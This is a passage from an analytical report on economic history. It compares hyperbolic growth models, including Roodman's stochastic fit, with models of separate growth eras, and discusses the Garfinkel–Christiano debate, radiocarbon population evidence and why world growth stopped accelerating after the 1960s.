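Most of the hyperbolic models described so far are smooth curves, and any gap between the curve and the data is treated as an error with no effect on later dates. But in a hyperbolic economy, a shock affects all later growth. Suppose a plague destroys a fifth of the output of an economy that is growing at 0.1% a year with a B of 0.55. A smaller economy grows more slowly, so the growth rate falls to about 0.088%, and output takes 237 years to recover. The economy then follows its original path, 237 years late. This delay matters little while growth is slow, but fifteen centuries after the plague, when the economy would otherwise be growing at nearly 0.6% a year, output is 64% lower than it would have been, compared with 20% lower under exponential growth.

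A smooth curve with independent errors doesn't account for the persistence of shocks. If output is below the curve in 1400, it will probably be below it in 1500 too, so standard errors calculated as if the two dates were independent evidence are too small. Such a fit also tends to understate the chance of extreme outcomes, because the effects of early shocks compound.

Roodman built a model that takes account of these effects. He wrote the paper in 2020 and posted it to a preprint server in May 2026. Its data end in 2019.

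### Adding shocks to the growth equation

In simplified form, the model is Roodman's single-input growth equation with random shocks added:

growth rate = s × y^B − d + random shock

The scale effect is s × y^B, and d is the rate of loss. Shocks arrive continuously, so the model gives a range of likely outputs after any length of time. Roodman needed to handle uneven intervals because the first two dates in his series are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

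Roodman chose the size of the shocks for mathematical convenience. A typical year's shock changes output by a proportion σ × y^(B/2), where σ is another constant, so shocks are a larger share of output in a larger economy. In the smooth model, x = y^(−B) falls in a straight line. With shocks of this size, x follows a random process that the mathematician William Feller studied in 1951 and that financial economists also use. Output becomes infinite when x reaches zero, and Roodman can calculate the probability of that with a formula. He notes that tying the shocks to B may misstate how random history has been.

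He estimated the four constants by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed figures most probable. The calculation compares each figure with a forecast based on the one before it.

With Roodman's preferred constants, the economy of 10,000 BCE grows by about 0.016% a year on average, or 17% in a thousand years. Random shocks typically push output up or down by about 16% over the same period, so luck matters about as much as the trend. Of his twenty simulated histories that all start from the same GWP, one explodes by 3000 BCE, while others still haven't exploded by 5000 CE.

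### Four estimates of B

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. The last two columns give results from tests described further below.

| Data begin | Data after 1950 | B | Standard error | Even-spread test (p) | Independence test (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE (preferred) | every ten years | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.005 | under 0.001 |
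| One million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| One million BCE | every year | 0.52 | 0.03 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

All four estimates are at least ten standard errors above zero. Roodman's preferred estimate is near the bottom of AI Impacts' range of 0.5 to 0.75 and one standard error above the 0.5 that the Korotayev group's equations imply for GWP. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because language developed about 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, and before then a new technique may have spread no faster than the descendants of its inventors.

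Using annual data after 1950 lowers B in both cases, and Roodman suspects that short-term fluctuations are the cause. When output is temporarily above its trend, it tends to grow more slowly the next year as it returns to the trend. In annual data, high output then goes with slow growth, the opposite of a scale effect. These fluctuations appear only in the modern data, where output is largest, so he expects them to reduce B more than s.

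Annual data also give recent decades more influence. In the annual data, 69 of the 97 steps between observations fall after 1950, compared with 7 of 35 in the preferred sample. If the model were right, the same B would suit every period and this difference wouldn't matter, so the gap between the estimates is a sign that the model is wrong somewhere.

One likely problem is that the preferred constants make modern shocks too large. They imply that a typical shock in 2019 would change output by about 10% in a year, but in Roodman's data, annual growth since 1950 has always been between −0.7% and 7.3%. A lower B makes modern shocks smaller, which may be another reason why annual data favour a lower value.

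The estimates depend less on the choice of historical series. Switching to De Long's figures, with both series ending in 2000, lowers B from 0.60 to 0.52. Shifting the data towards the edges of HYDE's error ranges also changes the estimates only moderately. Roodman considered testing the model on separate regions but found the data inadequate. Eurasia dominates the world total throughout, and the series for the Americas before European contact is too short and uncertain.

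### What the constants say about ideas

In the preferred sample, the estimated rate of loss is only 0.003% a year, and its standard error is nearly four times as large, so the true rate could easily be zero. Buildings and machines wear out far faster. Roodman thinks such a low rate makes sense only if knowledge is the stock that matters in the long run.

He also converts B into φ, the exponent that describes how past ideas affect new ones. If doubling labour and capital doubles output, and richer technology affects investment only in technology itself, then near an explosion

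φ = 2B − 1/(2B)

A value of 0.55 for B gives a φ of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18. This is close to zero, the value at which past discoveries make new ones neither harder nor easier to find. The long-run data therefore show no clear tendency, although the other three samples give values of φ from −0.31 to 0.46.

Modern research looks much less productive. Roodman adapted a method from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues to American data for 1930 to 2015 and estimated φ at about −3, which gives a B of only 0.15 by the formula above. Growth would still accelerate, but much more weakly than the historical fit implies.

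### Population and income per person

For population since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates a B of 0.56 (standard error 0.07), about half the 1.03 that Kremer found. Roodman's simulations suggest that Kremer's method has little bias, so the difference probably comes mostly from the data. Roodman's series starts much later than Kremer's and includes nearly three more decades of slowing population growth.

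The model fits income per person less well. B is 1.70 (standard error 0.34) for the world and 0.95 (standard error 0.26) for France. Roodman uses France to represent the world's most productive economies because its records, which include wages paid for work on Chartres Cathedral, are unusually long.

Income per person barely changed for thousands of years and then rose suddenly, and the fit needs a high B to reproduce such a sharp turn. Even so, the model's timing is badly wrong. When Roodman starts it in 10,000 BCE, the median path for both income series explodes by 6600 BCE, more than eight thousand years before incomes began to rise quickly.

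He didn't expect the model to fit income per person well, because a society can reinvest its output in more workers, machines and research, but it can't invest income per person in income per person. The result still affects how to read the GWP fit, because the GWP curve joins a long period when mainly population grew to a short one when income per person also grew quickly, and it is smoother than the history of income per person alone.

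### Where the model does well

Roodman tested the model over the whole period by simulating 10,000 histories from 10,000 BCE, varying the constants slightly to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. He calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen.

This test is less demanding than it sounds, because Roodman had already fitted the constants to the same history and the simulated histories vary widely. With the preferred constants, half of them explode by 1527. The dates aren't independent either, since an economy near the middle of the range in the year 500 will probably still be near the middle in 600.

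The comparison with exponential growth is stronger evidence. Roodman refitted the model with s set to zero, which leaves a constant average growth rate plus random shocks. The hyperbolic version fits far better in all four samples. In his preferred sample, the test statistic is 61.7, and values above 3.8 reject constant growth at the 5% level.

### Where it fails

Roodman also checked the model one step at a time by calculating each observation's percentile in the forecast based on the previous observation. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a high percentile should not make the next one more likely to be high. The p-values in the table give the chance, if the model is right, of a result at least this far from what it implies.

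The two versions with annual data fail both tests. The versions with ten-yearly data pass the even-spread test, though Roodman warns that they may pass only because they have so few observations. But they fail the independence test, because high percentiles cluster together and so do low ones.

Roodman also tested the model by predicting GWP at 14 dates, each time fitting the model only to earlier data. Actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's forecast from data up to 1700. GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those forecasts already took account of the faster growth before each date. If the model were right, 14 results would include three in a row above the 90th percentile only about 1% of the time. The last four results, from 1990 to 2019, are all low.

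The pattern is similar with the preferred constants. The table gives the model's growth rate for each period if the period starts from actual GWP and has no further shocks.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Model's growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.3% |
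| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 7.4% |

Actual growth was faster than the model's from 1820 until the 1970s, and by the largest factor between 1870 and 1913. After the 1970s, it fell behind by a widening margin. The percentiles have declined steadily since 1960, so the decline began while growth was still faster than the model's.

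Errors in the data could explain the high result for 1820, because the estimate of GWP in 1700 is uncertain, but they are much less likely to explain the later pattern. The model's failure since 1980 is especially clear, because its growth rate nearly doubles while the actual rate hardly changes.

The large shocks help explain how the preferred version can still pass the even-spread test. The model allows for such big swings in a modern economy that nine years at half the expected growth rate count as only moderately bad luck.

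### A million years without a takeoff

Fitted to the longest series, with annual data after 1950, the model gives an economy that starts in one million BCE a 97.8% chance of never taking off. Roodman plotted 99 simulated histories from that date, and only one took off within a quarter of a million years.

The model economy starts below the size at which reinvestment balances losses, so only a long run of good luck can start lasting growth. With the fitted constants, the two balance at an output of about $77 million, enough for some 193,000 people at subsistence. The economy starts with 125,000 people and an output of $50 million. At that size, reinvestment adds about 0.0032% a year and losses subtract 0.0040%.

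Roodman offers two explanations. The first is that the model may be roughly right, in which case humanity was lucky. People can study economic history only where civilisation developed, so they would find themselves in a successful history however unlikely success was. This is an example of the anthropic principle, the idea that observers can find themselves only in conditions that allow them to exist.

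Alternatively, the model may leave out something essential, and Roodman says it surely does. It has only one variable, so it can't represent the Malthusian process that helps a population recover after it shrinks. It also uses the same constants before and after people had language.

The missing recovery process seems the better explanation, because the 97.8% figure depends so heavily on the choice of data. If Roodman uses data at ten-year intervals after 1950, the chance of never taking off drops to 61%, with a standard error of 51 percentage points, which leaves almost any probability possible. An estimate of early humans' chance of survival shouldn't depend much on how often someone samples twentieth-century output. In the preferred sample, which starts in 10,000 BCE with a much larger economy, the chance of never taking off is far below one in a million.

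### One exponential against one hyperbola

Roodman compared the hyperbola with only one alternative, a single exponential whose average growth rate never changes. His results are strong evidence against that model, but not against Hanson's sequence of exponentials. He didn't fit such a sequence to the same data with a similar treatment of shocks, so his tests can't show whether it fits better than the hyperbola.

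The clustered errors are also inconclusive. A jump to a new growth mode, followed by steady growth, could make a hyperbola's forecasts too low for a while and then too high, but so could shocks that last for decades, such as a long period of good or bad institutions. Roodman's model doesn't allow for such lasting shocks, because it assumes that each shock is independent of earlier ones. A fair comparison would need to include them in both models and account for the extra flexibility of Hanson's, which has eight adjustable constants to Roodman's four.

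## Does history favour one accelerating curve or separate jumps?

Garfinkel compared a hyperbola running from the start of farming to the twentieth century with a stronger rival than constant growth, a one-off rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution. He posted the comparison, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2020. He found almost nothing to suggest that the modern rise continued an older trend, and thought a one-off transition was at least as consistent with the evidence as the hyperbola. Christiano and Roodman replied at length in the comments.

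### Why a positive B settles little

Everyone in this debate accepts that growth is much faster now than in 1500. Any lasting rise in the growth rate produces a positive B if the data cover the periods before and after it. Garfinkel gives the example of an economy that doesn't grow before 1700 and then grows at a steady 2%. A regression on its whole history gives a B well above zero, even though growth in that economy never depended on size.

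Hanson's CES model is a more realistic example. In it, output rose about 480-fold under hunting, then grew 246 times as fast under farming. Output rose about 190-fold under farming, and industry's eventual growth rate is 144 times farming's. On a logarithmic plot of growth rate against output, a line through the same corner of each step has a slope of about 0.9. So even if history had followed Hanson's model exactly, someone with only one observation per era would conclude that growth was hyperbolic, with a B close to 1.

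The two models therefore disagree mainly about growth within an era. The farming era is the best era for comparing them, because it lasted thousands of years and there are at least some population estimates for it.

### Growth within the farming era

The table uses the population series from Roodman's paper. Each of the last three columns starts from the actual growth rate in the first row and gives the rate a smooth model would imply for the population sizes in each later row.

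| Period | Actual growth per year | B = 0 | B = 0.5 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.14% | 0.39% |
| 1–1000 | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.22% | 0.94% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 0.06% | 0.28% | 1.5% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.16% | 0.06% | 0.35% | 2.3% |

Actual growth mostly lies between the values in the columns for B = 0 and B = 0.5, although between the years 1 and 1000 it is slightly below both. It is far from the values in the column for B = 1.

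Garfinkel's regression gives a similar result. He fitted the growth equation to population estimates from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding later observations one at a time. B stays significantly below 1, but it doesn't become significantly greater than 0 until the data extend to about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

That interval is consistent with exponential growth, but also with a moderate scale effect. Its upper end is close to the 0.56 that Roodman estimated from the whole population series.

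The result also depends on how much weight each observation gets. When Garfinkel weighted the observations by the length of time they covered, B was significantly positive for most of the period. But this came mainly from one observation, growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. When he removed it, B was again not significantly above zero until around the Industrial Revolution.

In Roodman's series, population rises from 4 to 5 million over those five thousand years, less than 0.005% a year, and then grows about thirteen times as fast over the next four thousand. If we compare only the earliest and latest growth rates before 1700, B is about 0.75 with the early observation and 0.3 without it. A jump from hunting to farming would have the same effect on the estimate, so the early observation can't show that growth was hyperbolic.

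Garfinkel doesn't put much weight on any of this because he considers the data very poor. He traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

### Christiano's calculation

Christiano thinks a regression on growth rates is a bad test because it is so sensitive to noise. He would compare average growth over periods as long and as far apart as possible. The world economy grew about fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous ten thousand years, it would have grown by a factor of

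5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

In Roodman's series, gross world product grew only 49-fold in the ten thousand years before the year 1. Christiano concludes that growth must have been much slower in that period than afterward.

This is a strong argument against one steady growth rate since 10,000 BCE, but a much weaker one against Hanson's model, in which farming doesn't become the larger part of the economy until about 4900 BCE. If output hardly grew before then and doubled every 909 years afterwards, it would have grown about 41-fold by the year 1, close to the actual figure. The slow average could therefore come from several thousand years in which most people were still hunters.

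Christiano acknowledges that the calculation also depends on the population estimate for the year 1. He notes that if output only doubled between then and 1500, the same method implies growth of about 100-fold over the previous ten thousand years. He finds it plausible that the estimate is wrong by a factor of two or more.

But he doesn't think discarding the weak data helps the case for jumps. The slow growth after the year 1 is one of the main observations against continuous acceleration, and it would have to be discarded too.

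### Years or doublings?

This disagreement depends on how much each period should count. Christiano expects the growth rate to change on a timescale set by the current doubling time, so a thousand years without acceleration would be unremarkable in an economy that takes a thousand years to double, but very surprising in one that doubles every twenty. By this reasoning, a period's weight should depend more on its number of doublings than on its length in years. GWP doubled about 7.4 times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and has doubled about 8.1 times since, so more than half of the evidence comes from the last five centuries. Christiano regards the changes between 10,000 BCE and 1500 as about a third of the evidence for choosing between the models.

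He also argues that three exponentials fit the data since 1500 very badly, because growth kept speeding up. Garfinkel answers that a transition between eras could easily take a few centuries. He adds that the period began with an unusual event, the European arrival in the Americas, after which maize and potatoes spread through the Old World and probably caused much of its population growth.

Garfinkel has the better argument if the question is what caused the Industrial Revolution. Both theories are meant to explain the acceleration after 1500, so its existence can't favour either of them. Kremer's theory also implies that growth was already rising long before 1500, so evidence from that earlier period could count against it. For forecasting, though, there is no reason to ignore the best data available, and Garfinkel agrees.

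### What would count as a failure?

Garfinkel began by testing the claim that growth rises in proportion to the size of the economy, so that B is 1. Roodman objected that he should test whether B is greater than zero. An economy with a B of 0.5 also reaches a singularity, so rejecting a value of 1 shows only that Kremer's estimate was too high. Garfinkel agreed, but he had kept the stricter version in parts of his essay because values of 0 and 1 are different enough to tell apart, at least tentatively, on radiocarbon graphs.

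Roodman's other objection was that nobody can test a claim that growth "tended to be roughly proportional" to size without saying how large and how persistent the departures may be. Suppose a model says

y = f(t) + e

where f(t) is the curve and e is the error. If e can be anything, every curve fits, and Roodman suggests the profile of the Manhattan skyline as an example. The usual requirement is that errors average zero and are independent of each other. A bad curve then gives itself away. If it levels off in 1950 while population keeps rising, every later error is positive.

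Garfinkel responded that, if the hyperbolic model is right, the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5 given perfect population data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a realistic treatment of shocks. His own regression used normally distributed errors, and he said that Roodman's method might give a different result. An interval whose upper end is about 0.5 puts the model on the borderline of meeting this condition.

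Roodman asked whether the apparent jumps could be just noise around a hyperbola, and found that within his model they could not. He concedes that it is quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes.

### Regional surges in the radiocarbon record

Garfinkel's essay collects radiocarbon studies of regional populations, which was Roodman's favourite part of it. Most of the studies show a huge, concentrated spike in population growth, and in many of them the population then stays flat or even declines. Archaeologists often attribute the spike to the start of intensive farming. Average growth over the few thousand years around a spike is about as fast as estimated world population growth between the years 1 and 1500. If some early farming populations already grew that fast, the later rate didn't require a much larger world population.

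Christiano was unconvinced because he had fitted similar curves to simulations of continuous growth with random shocks, and individual runs looked much the same. Anyone free to choose the date of the break can usually find two exponentials that fit. He also asked whether "intensive agriculture" had any definition apart from the rise in population itself, and Garfinkel wasn't sure. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for choosing between the models.

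Even if growth did jump in individual regions, the jumps might not show up in the world total, because farming, and later industry, took hold at different times in different places.

Other radiocarbon evidence casts doubt on whether farming sped up growth at all. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2015) found that early farming societies in Europe grew no faster than foraging societies in North America at the same time. *Analysis Suggests Farming Not Responsible for Population Boom* (Archaeology, 2015) estimates the foragers' growth at 0.041% a year, based on charcoal hearths in Wyoming and Colorado. The record covers 13,000 to 6,000 years ago (Bettinger, 2016, *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*).

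Growth of 0.041% a year is more than a hundred times as fast as Hanson's hunting mode, and it matches the average growth rate of world population between 10,000 BCE and 1500 in Roodman's series. This fits poorly with a model in which farming brought a jump in growth. It also fits poorly with Kremer's model, which implies slower growth in the smaller, isolated population of the Americas.

Foragers can't have grown at this rate for most of prehistory, because ten people would have become 4 million in about 31,000 years. More likely, populations grew quickly when they had room and then stopped. Radiocarbon dates from hunter-gatherer sites in Texas also suggest waves of growth separated by periods of saturation. The hunting and farming eras may then have differed less in how fast populations could grow than in how long they could keep growing. Alternatively, the correction for decayed charcoal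 may be too small, which would make the same false growth appear on both continents.

### Was the Industrial Revolution sudden?

Some of the best evidence on when modern growth began comes from England. The economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a misleading guide to productivity because they rose when plague killed many workers and fell when population recovered. After allowing for this, the economists found no productivity growth before about 1600, modest growth over the next two centuries, and faster growth from about 1810.

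Three and a half centuries without growth look more like a separate era than part of a rising curve, but the hyperbolic model also implies very little growth for this period. In Kremer's simplest version, with an α of 2/3, technology improves about a third as fast as population grows. World population rose by about 65% between 1000 and 1500, which implies that technology improved by only 18%. Growth that slow would be hard to detect in medieval wages. The English estimates are clearer evidence against a single sudden break around 1800, because productivity had already been rising for two hundred years by then.

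In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley also lowered earlier estimates of British growth in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution, which made the change look more gradual. A gradual start doesn't rule out a transition, though, because the change from farming to industry takes centuries in Hanson's CES model.

Garfinkel's main historical argument is about where the Industrial Revolution happened. Britain produced a hugely disproportionate share of the key inventions, while China, with about thirty times as many people and a similar level of development, made very little technological progress. This is strange if population drives invention. He also notes that the prominent economic historians he has read, including Joel Mokyr and Robert Allen, describe some kind of transition.

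Christiano replied that Europe was already exceptional by 1700. By the figures he used, its population grew by about 60% between 1000 and 1500 and by another 60% in the next two centuries. He expected China would have industrialised within a few centuries anyway. In a model where random shocks can shift events by about 500 years, it makes little difference whether Europe or China went first.

Garfinkel wasn't persuaded that Europe's growth had been unprecedented. McEvedy and Jones estimate that China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, faster than Europe's grew between 1500 and 1700, though Guinnane considers their figures little more than guesses. China's later surge came largely from new crops and newly cultivated land. Garfinkel cites estimates that China's industrial output fell by half between 1600 and 1840, and its income per person by about a quarter. Christiano accepted that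 the surge looked temporary but still thought there was a good chance of rapid innovation in China within another 500 years.

They disagree partly about how much a model should explain. A model of world output can treat Britain's lead as luck and still be right about the average pace of change. But a model that allows for that much luck would also be consistent with an industrial revolution in 1300 or 2300, so the actual date is only weak evidence for it.

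### Counting the constants

Hanson's comparison, in which his curves had an average error of under 2% and the best hyperbola 10%, looks like strong evidence for separate modes. His curves also have more adjustable constants:

| Model | Constants to estimate | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth hyperbola | overall speed, B, singularity date | 3 |
| Roodman's hyperbola with shocks | overall speed, B, rate of loss, size of shocks | 4 |
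| Three modes with output thresholds and shocks | three growth rates, two thresholds, size of shocks | 6 |
| Hanson's sum of exponentials | four sizes, four growth rates | 8 |
| Hanson's CES model | three sizes, three growth rates, two powers | 8 |

Extra constants need a penalty because they improve the fit even when they only follow noise. A straight line can pass exactly through any two points, and a curve with eight constants can often pass through eight, whatever produced them. One common penalty is the Akaike information criterion. For each model it takes

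n × ln(mean squared error) + 2 × number of constants

where n is the number of observations, and the model with the lower total wins. Hanson had 54 observations. If we square his average errors as a rough substitute for the mean squared error, his sum of exponentials gains about 185 points from its better fit and loses only 10 for its five extra constants. A stricter penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, would take away about 20. So the number of constants alone doesn't explain Hanson's advantage.

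More seriously, both criteria, in this form, assume independent errors. The data swing around Hanson's curve for centuries at a time, so neighbouring observations carry mostly the same information. If the 54 observations contain only ten or so independent pieces of information, eight constants could fit them closely whether or not the model is right. The comparison also particularly disadvantages the smooth hyperbola, because one early shock can move a hyperbolic economy permanently off its predicted path. Hanson's comparison is therefore evidence against a hyperbola without shocks, but it is weak evidence about Roodman's version, which includes them.

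Christiano uses probability to argue for penalising extra constants. Suppose a model has four more constants than its rival, and each could plausibly take any of ten values. That gives 10,000 combinations, so each starts with a ten-thousandth of the model's initial probability. The best combination has to make the data 10,000 times as probable to make up for this. Christiano also predicted, but didn't test, that if both models included noise, Roodman's would fit China's population history better than a sequence of exponentials would, despite having fewer constants.

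Another commenter found the argument from simplicity only mildly compelling, because knowledge of similar systems can outweigh it. Garfinkel likewise gives historical accounts and differences between modern countries at least as much weight as simplicity. He considers the two explanations about equally plausible.

The fairest test would probably use the six-constant model in the table. It has distinct eras, but shocks can delay or advance each transition, as they would in a hyperbolic economy.

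### Several hyperbolas, or several S-curves

Growth might also have come in separate hyperbolic stretches. Nielsen (2017), in *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, argues that the complicated curves of historical growth become very simple when plotted as reciprocals (1 divided by population or output), which fall in a straight line if B is 1. In an analysis of the past 12,000 years, he identifies three hyperbolic stretches of population growth: 10,000 to 500 BCE, 500 to 1200 CE and 1400 to 1950 CE. He concludes that there was no long stagnation and no takeoff.

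Three hyperbolas need six constants even with B fixed at 1, plus the dates each begins and ends, so this account is at least as flexible as Hanson's. Plotting reciprocals also makes recent changes hard to see, so a takeoff could easily go unnoticed. GWP was about $120 billion in 1000 and $741 billion in 1820, so a chart of reciprocals that starts in 1000 squeezes everything after 1820 into the bottom 16% of its height.

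S-curves are the opposite case, since growth slows at the end of each stretch. The economic historian Anton Howes explained this in his comment on Garfinkel's essay. When tractors replace ploughs, the first few hundred farmers gain a great deal, later ones gain less, and the gains end once every farm has a tractor. Many such improvements in quick succession can look like exponential growth, while long gaps between them look like stagnation. An improvement's effect on total output also depends on the size of its industry. An astonishing advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming.

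All of history could also follow one large S-curve. Korotayev now interprets the singularity date as an inflection point, after which the pace of change starts to slow. Such a curve can look just like a hyperbola until shortly before that point.

These possibilities can be combined. Karnofsky suggests in *a note on historical economic growth* that perfect information might reveal some periods of continuous acceleration and others that look like distinct modes. According to Roodman, François Meyer may have been the first to describe a law of acceleration in history, in 1947. Meyer picked out four upswings, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. The gaps between them are roughly 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each about 40% as long as the one before. If that pattern were real, growth would come in jumps, and the jumps would come at an accelerating rate. But a pattern is very easy to find in only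 four dates chosen in hindsight.

### Evidence that could decide the question

The models' predictions differ most clearly for the later part of the farming era. Under a hyperbolic model, the growth rate should have risen with population. Under Hanson's model, it should have stayed constant until industry began to matter, and under a series of S-curves, it should have fallen.

A reliable population figure for the year 1 would help a lot. If the estimates of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 438 million in 1500 are right, steady exponential growth between them gives 237 million in the year 1. A smooth hyperbola gives 88 million with B = 0.5 and 29 million with B = 1. The usual estimate is 168 million, and HYDE's range of 42 to 294 million includes both the exponential figure and the hyperbolic one with B = 0.5.

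A population estimate for one date wouldn't be enough to decide between the models, because a plague or a war just before it could move population far from both curves. Regions that had little contact with each other before 1500 would provide several separate histories. Radiocarbon dates could show whether growth between surges was steady, rising or close to zero, if archaeologists can correct reliably for lost samples.

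Christiano thinks China's population series is the only one of Garfinkel's datasets that should count as evidence on its own. Even if accurate, that series might not be decisive. World population grew about 3.6-fold between the years 1 and 1700, so a B of 0.5 implies that the growth rate almost doubled. China's population rose and fell so much over those centuries that a change of that size would be hard to detect.

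## Why did growth stop accelerating after the 1960s?

World output kept growing after the 1960s, but its growth rate stopped rising. In Roodman's data, the rate peaked at 5.0% a year in the 1960s and stayed between 3% and 4% from 1980 to 2019. According to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), output grew about 3% a year from 2019 to 2025, including the pandemic slump of 2020.

Population growth slowed much more. It peaked at 2.3% in 1963 and had fallen to 0.9% by 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Population Growth*. Our World in Data also reports that the world now has about 132 million births and 63 million deaths a year, a net gain of 69 million people. Women had five children on average in 1950 and have 2.24 today, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025).

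Slower population growth accounts for nearly all of the slowdown in GWP growth. Between 1960 and 1980, GWP grew by about 4.4% a year and population by 1.9%, so income per person grew by about 2.5%. Between 2000 and 2019, GWP grew by 3.7% a year and population by 1.2%, which again leaves 2.5%. But this doesn't explain why growth in income per person didn't accelerate, as it would have needed to for GWP to stay on a hyperbola.

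Growth stopped accelerating earlier at the frontier, the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes. Economists usually use the United States to represent the frontier. American income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and Davidson puts frontier growth since 1900 at about 2%, with no sign of a speedup. These two averages imply growth of roughly 1.2% to 1.3% a year between 1820 and 1900. So frontier growth rose around 1900 and then stayed about the same.

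### Richer people instead of more people

Supporters of the hyperbolic model blame the demographic transition, which broke the loop between population and ideas. In Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States, fertility has fallen since about 1880 even though incomes have kept rising.

In a typical demographic transition, death rates fall decades before birth rates do, and population grows fastest in between. Most poor countries went through this stage in the middle of the twentieth century, which is why world population growth peaked some eighty years after fertility began to fall at the frontier. Medicine and public health measures from abroad did much to lower their death rates, so their populations could grow quickly without a matching rise in local output.

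Economists disagree about why richer societies have fewer children, and Davidson compares two explanations. Fertility falls as income rises in a 2001 model by Charles Jones, and as technological progress speeds up in a model by Galor and Weil. In the second model, slower progress would raise fertility again, and the larger population would then speed progress up. Fertility has so far kept falling through decades of slower productivity growth, which fits Jones's explanation better.

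Davidson argues that slow growth since 1900 doesn't refute the hyperbolic models, because they assume that higher output produces more people and this stopped being true. That is reasonable, but it makes the models harder to test, because their supporters added the exception after growth had already departed from the curve.

### Did the singularity end in 1960?

Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), which grew out of a conversation with Christiano, is a popular version of this explanation. Alexander plots the doubling time of the world economy against the number of years before 2020. Doubling times fall in nearly a straight line for thousands of years, on course to reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but stop falling around 1960.

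Alexander argues that societies used to turn wealth into people, some of whom became inventors, but industrial societies turned more of it into machines. A tractor can do a labourer's work, but it can't invent anything. He also suggests that the Industrial Revolution was more the point at which output began to grow faster than women could bear children than a jump in total growth. Population growth could no longer absorb all the extra output, so people got richer.

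The chart, like others of its kind, depends partly on its reference date, and counting back from 2050 or 2100 brings the recent points much closer to a straight line. But Christiano's version, which plots doubling times against the size of the economy, shows the same break.

The 1960 date fits world totals better than it fits the pace of invention. A few rich countries produced most new technology, so if invention had been accelerating until 1960, incomes in those countries should have accelerated until then too. Instead, they had been growing at about 2% a year for sixty years. Alexander partly allows for this by noting that population growth slowed earlier in the advanced countries and that Britain left its hyperbolic path around 1900.

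World growth must then have risen between 1900 and 1960 largely for other reasons, such as falling death rates and poorer countries adopting existing technology. The last part of Alexander's straight line is therefore weak evidence that a larger population was speeding up invention.

The demographic transition explains why population growth slowed, but not why a larger population hasn't produced faster economic growth. World population has nearly tripled since 1960. In Kremer's simplest model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, so it should have nearly tripled as well.

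### Harder ideas and more researchers

Charles Jones's theory of semi-endogenous growth offers an answer: ideas get harder to find. His equation for technology appeared earlier with population as the source of ideas. With the number of researchers, R, in its place, and both sides divided by the level of technology, A, it becomes

growth rate of technology = g × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, each improvement in technology makes the next percentage gain harder. Growth can stay constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^(1−φ). If the number of researchers grows at the rate n, this gives

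steady growth rate = λ × n / (1−φ)

The steady rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. If λ is 1, φ is −2 and the research workforce grows by 3% a year, the steady rate of technology growth is 3%/3, or 1% a year.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this idea in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by dividing the growth rate of productivity by research effort. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth produced by each unit of effort had fallen by a factor of about 41. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) reports that their estimates of φ were significantly below 1 in almost every industry, and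 some were negative.

These results depend on how economists measure research and productivity. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, point out that formal research spending covers only a fraction of innovation and that data from before the Second World War are usually missing. They also cite Alexey Guzey and others, who found that the conclusion changes with the measure of productivity.

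Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth in income per person. One reason is that most other theories, like Roodman's system, produce steady growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value. Semi-endogenous models produce steady growth for any φ below 1, but only if the number of researchers keeps growing at a steady rate.

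The table continues the example. Technology starts at 1 and initially grows by 1% a year. The growth rate in each later year is in brackets.

| Years from now | Researchers grow 3% a year | Number of researchers stays fixed | Researchers decline 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (1%) | 1.00 (1%) | 1.00 (1%) |
| 50 | 1.65 (1%) | 1.36 (0.40%) | 1.30 (0.28%) |
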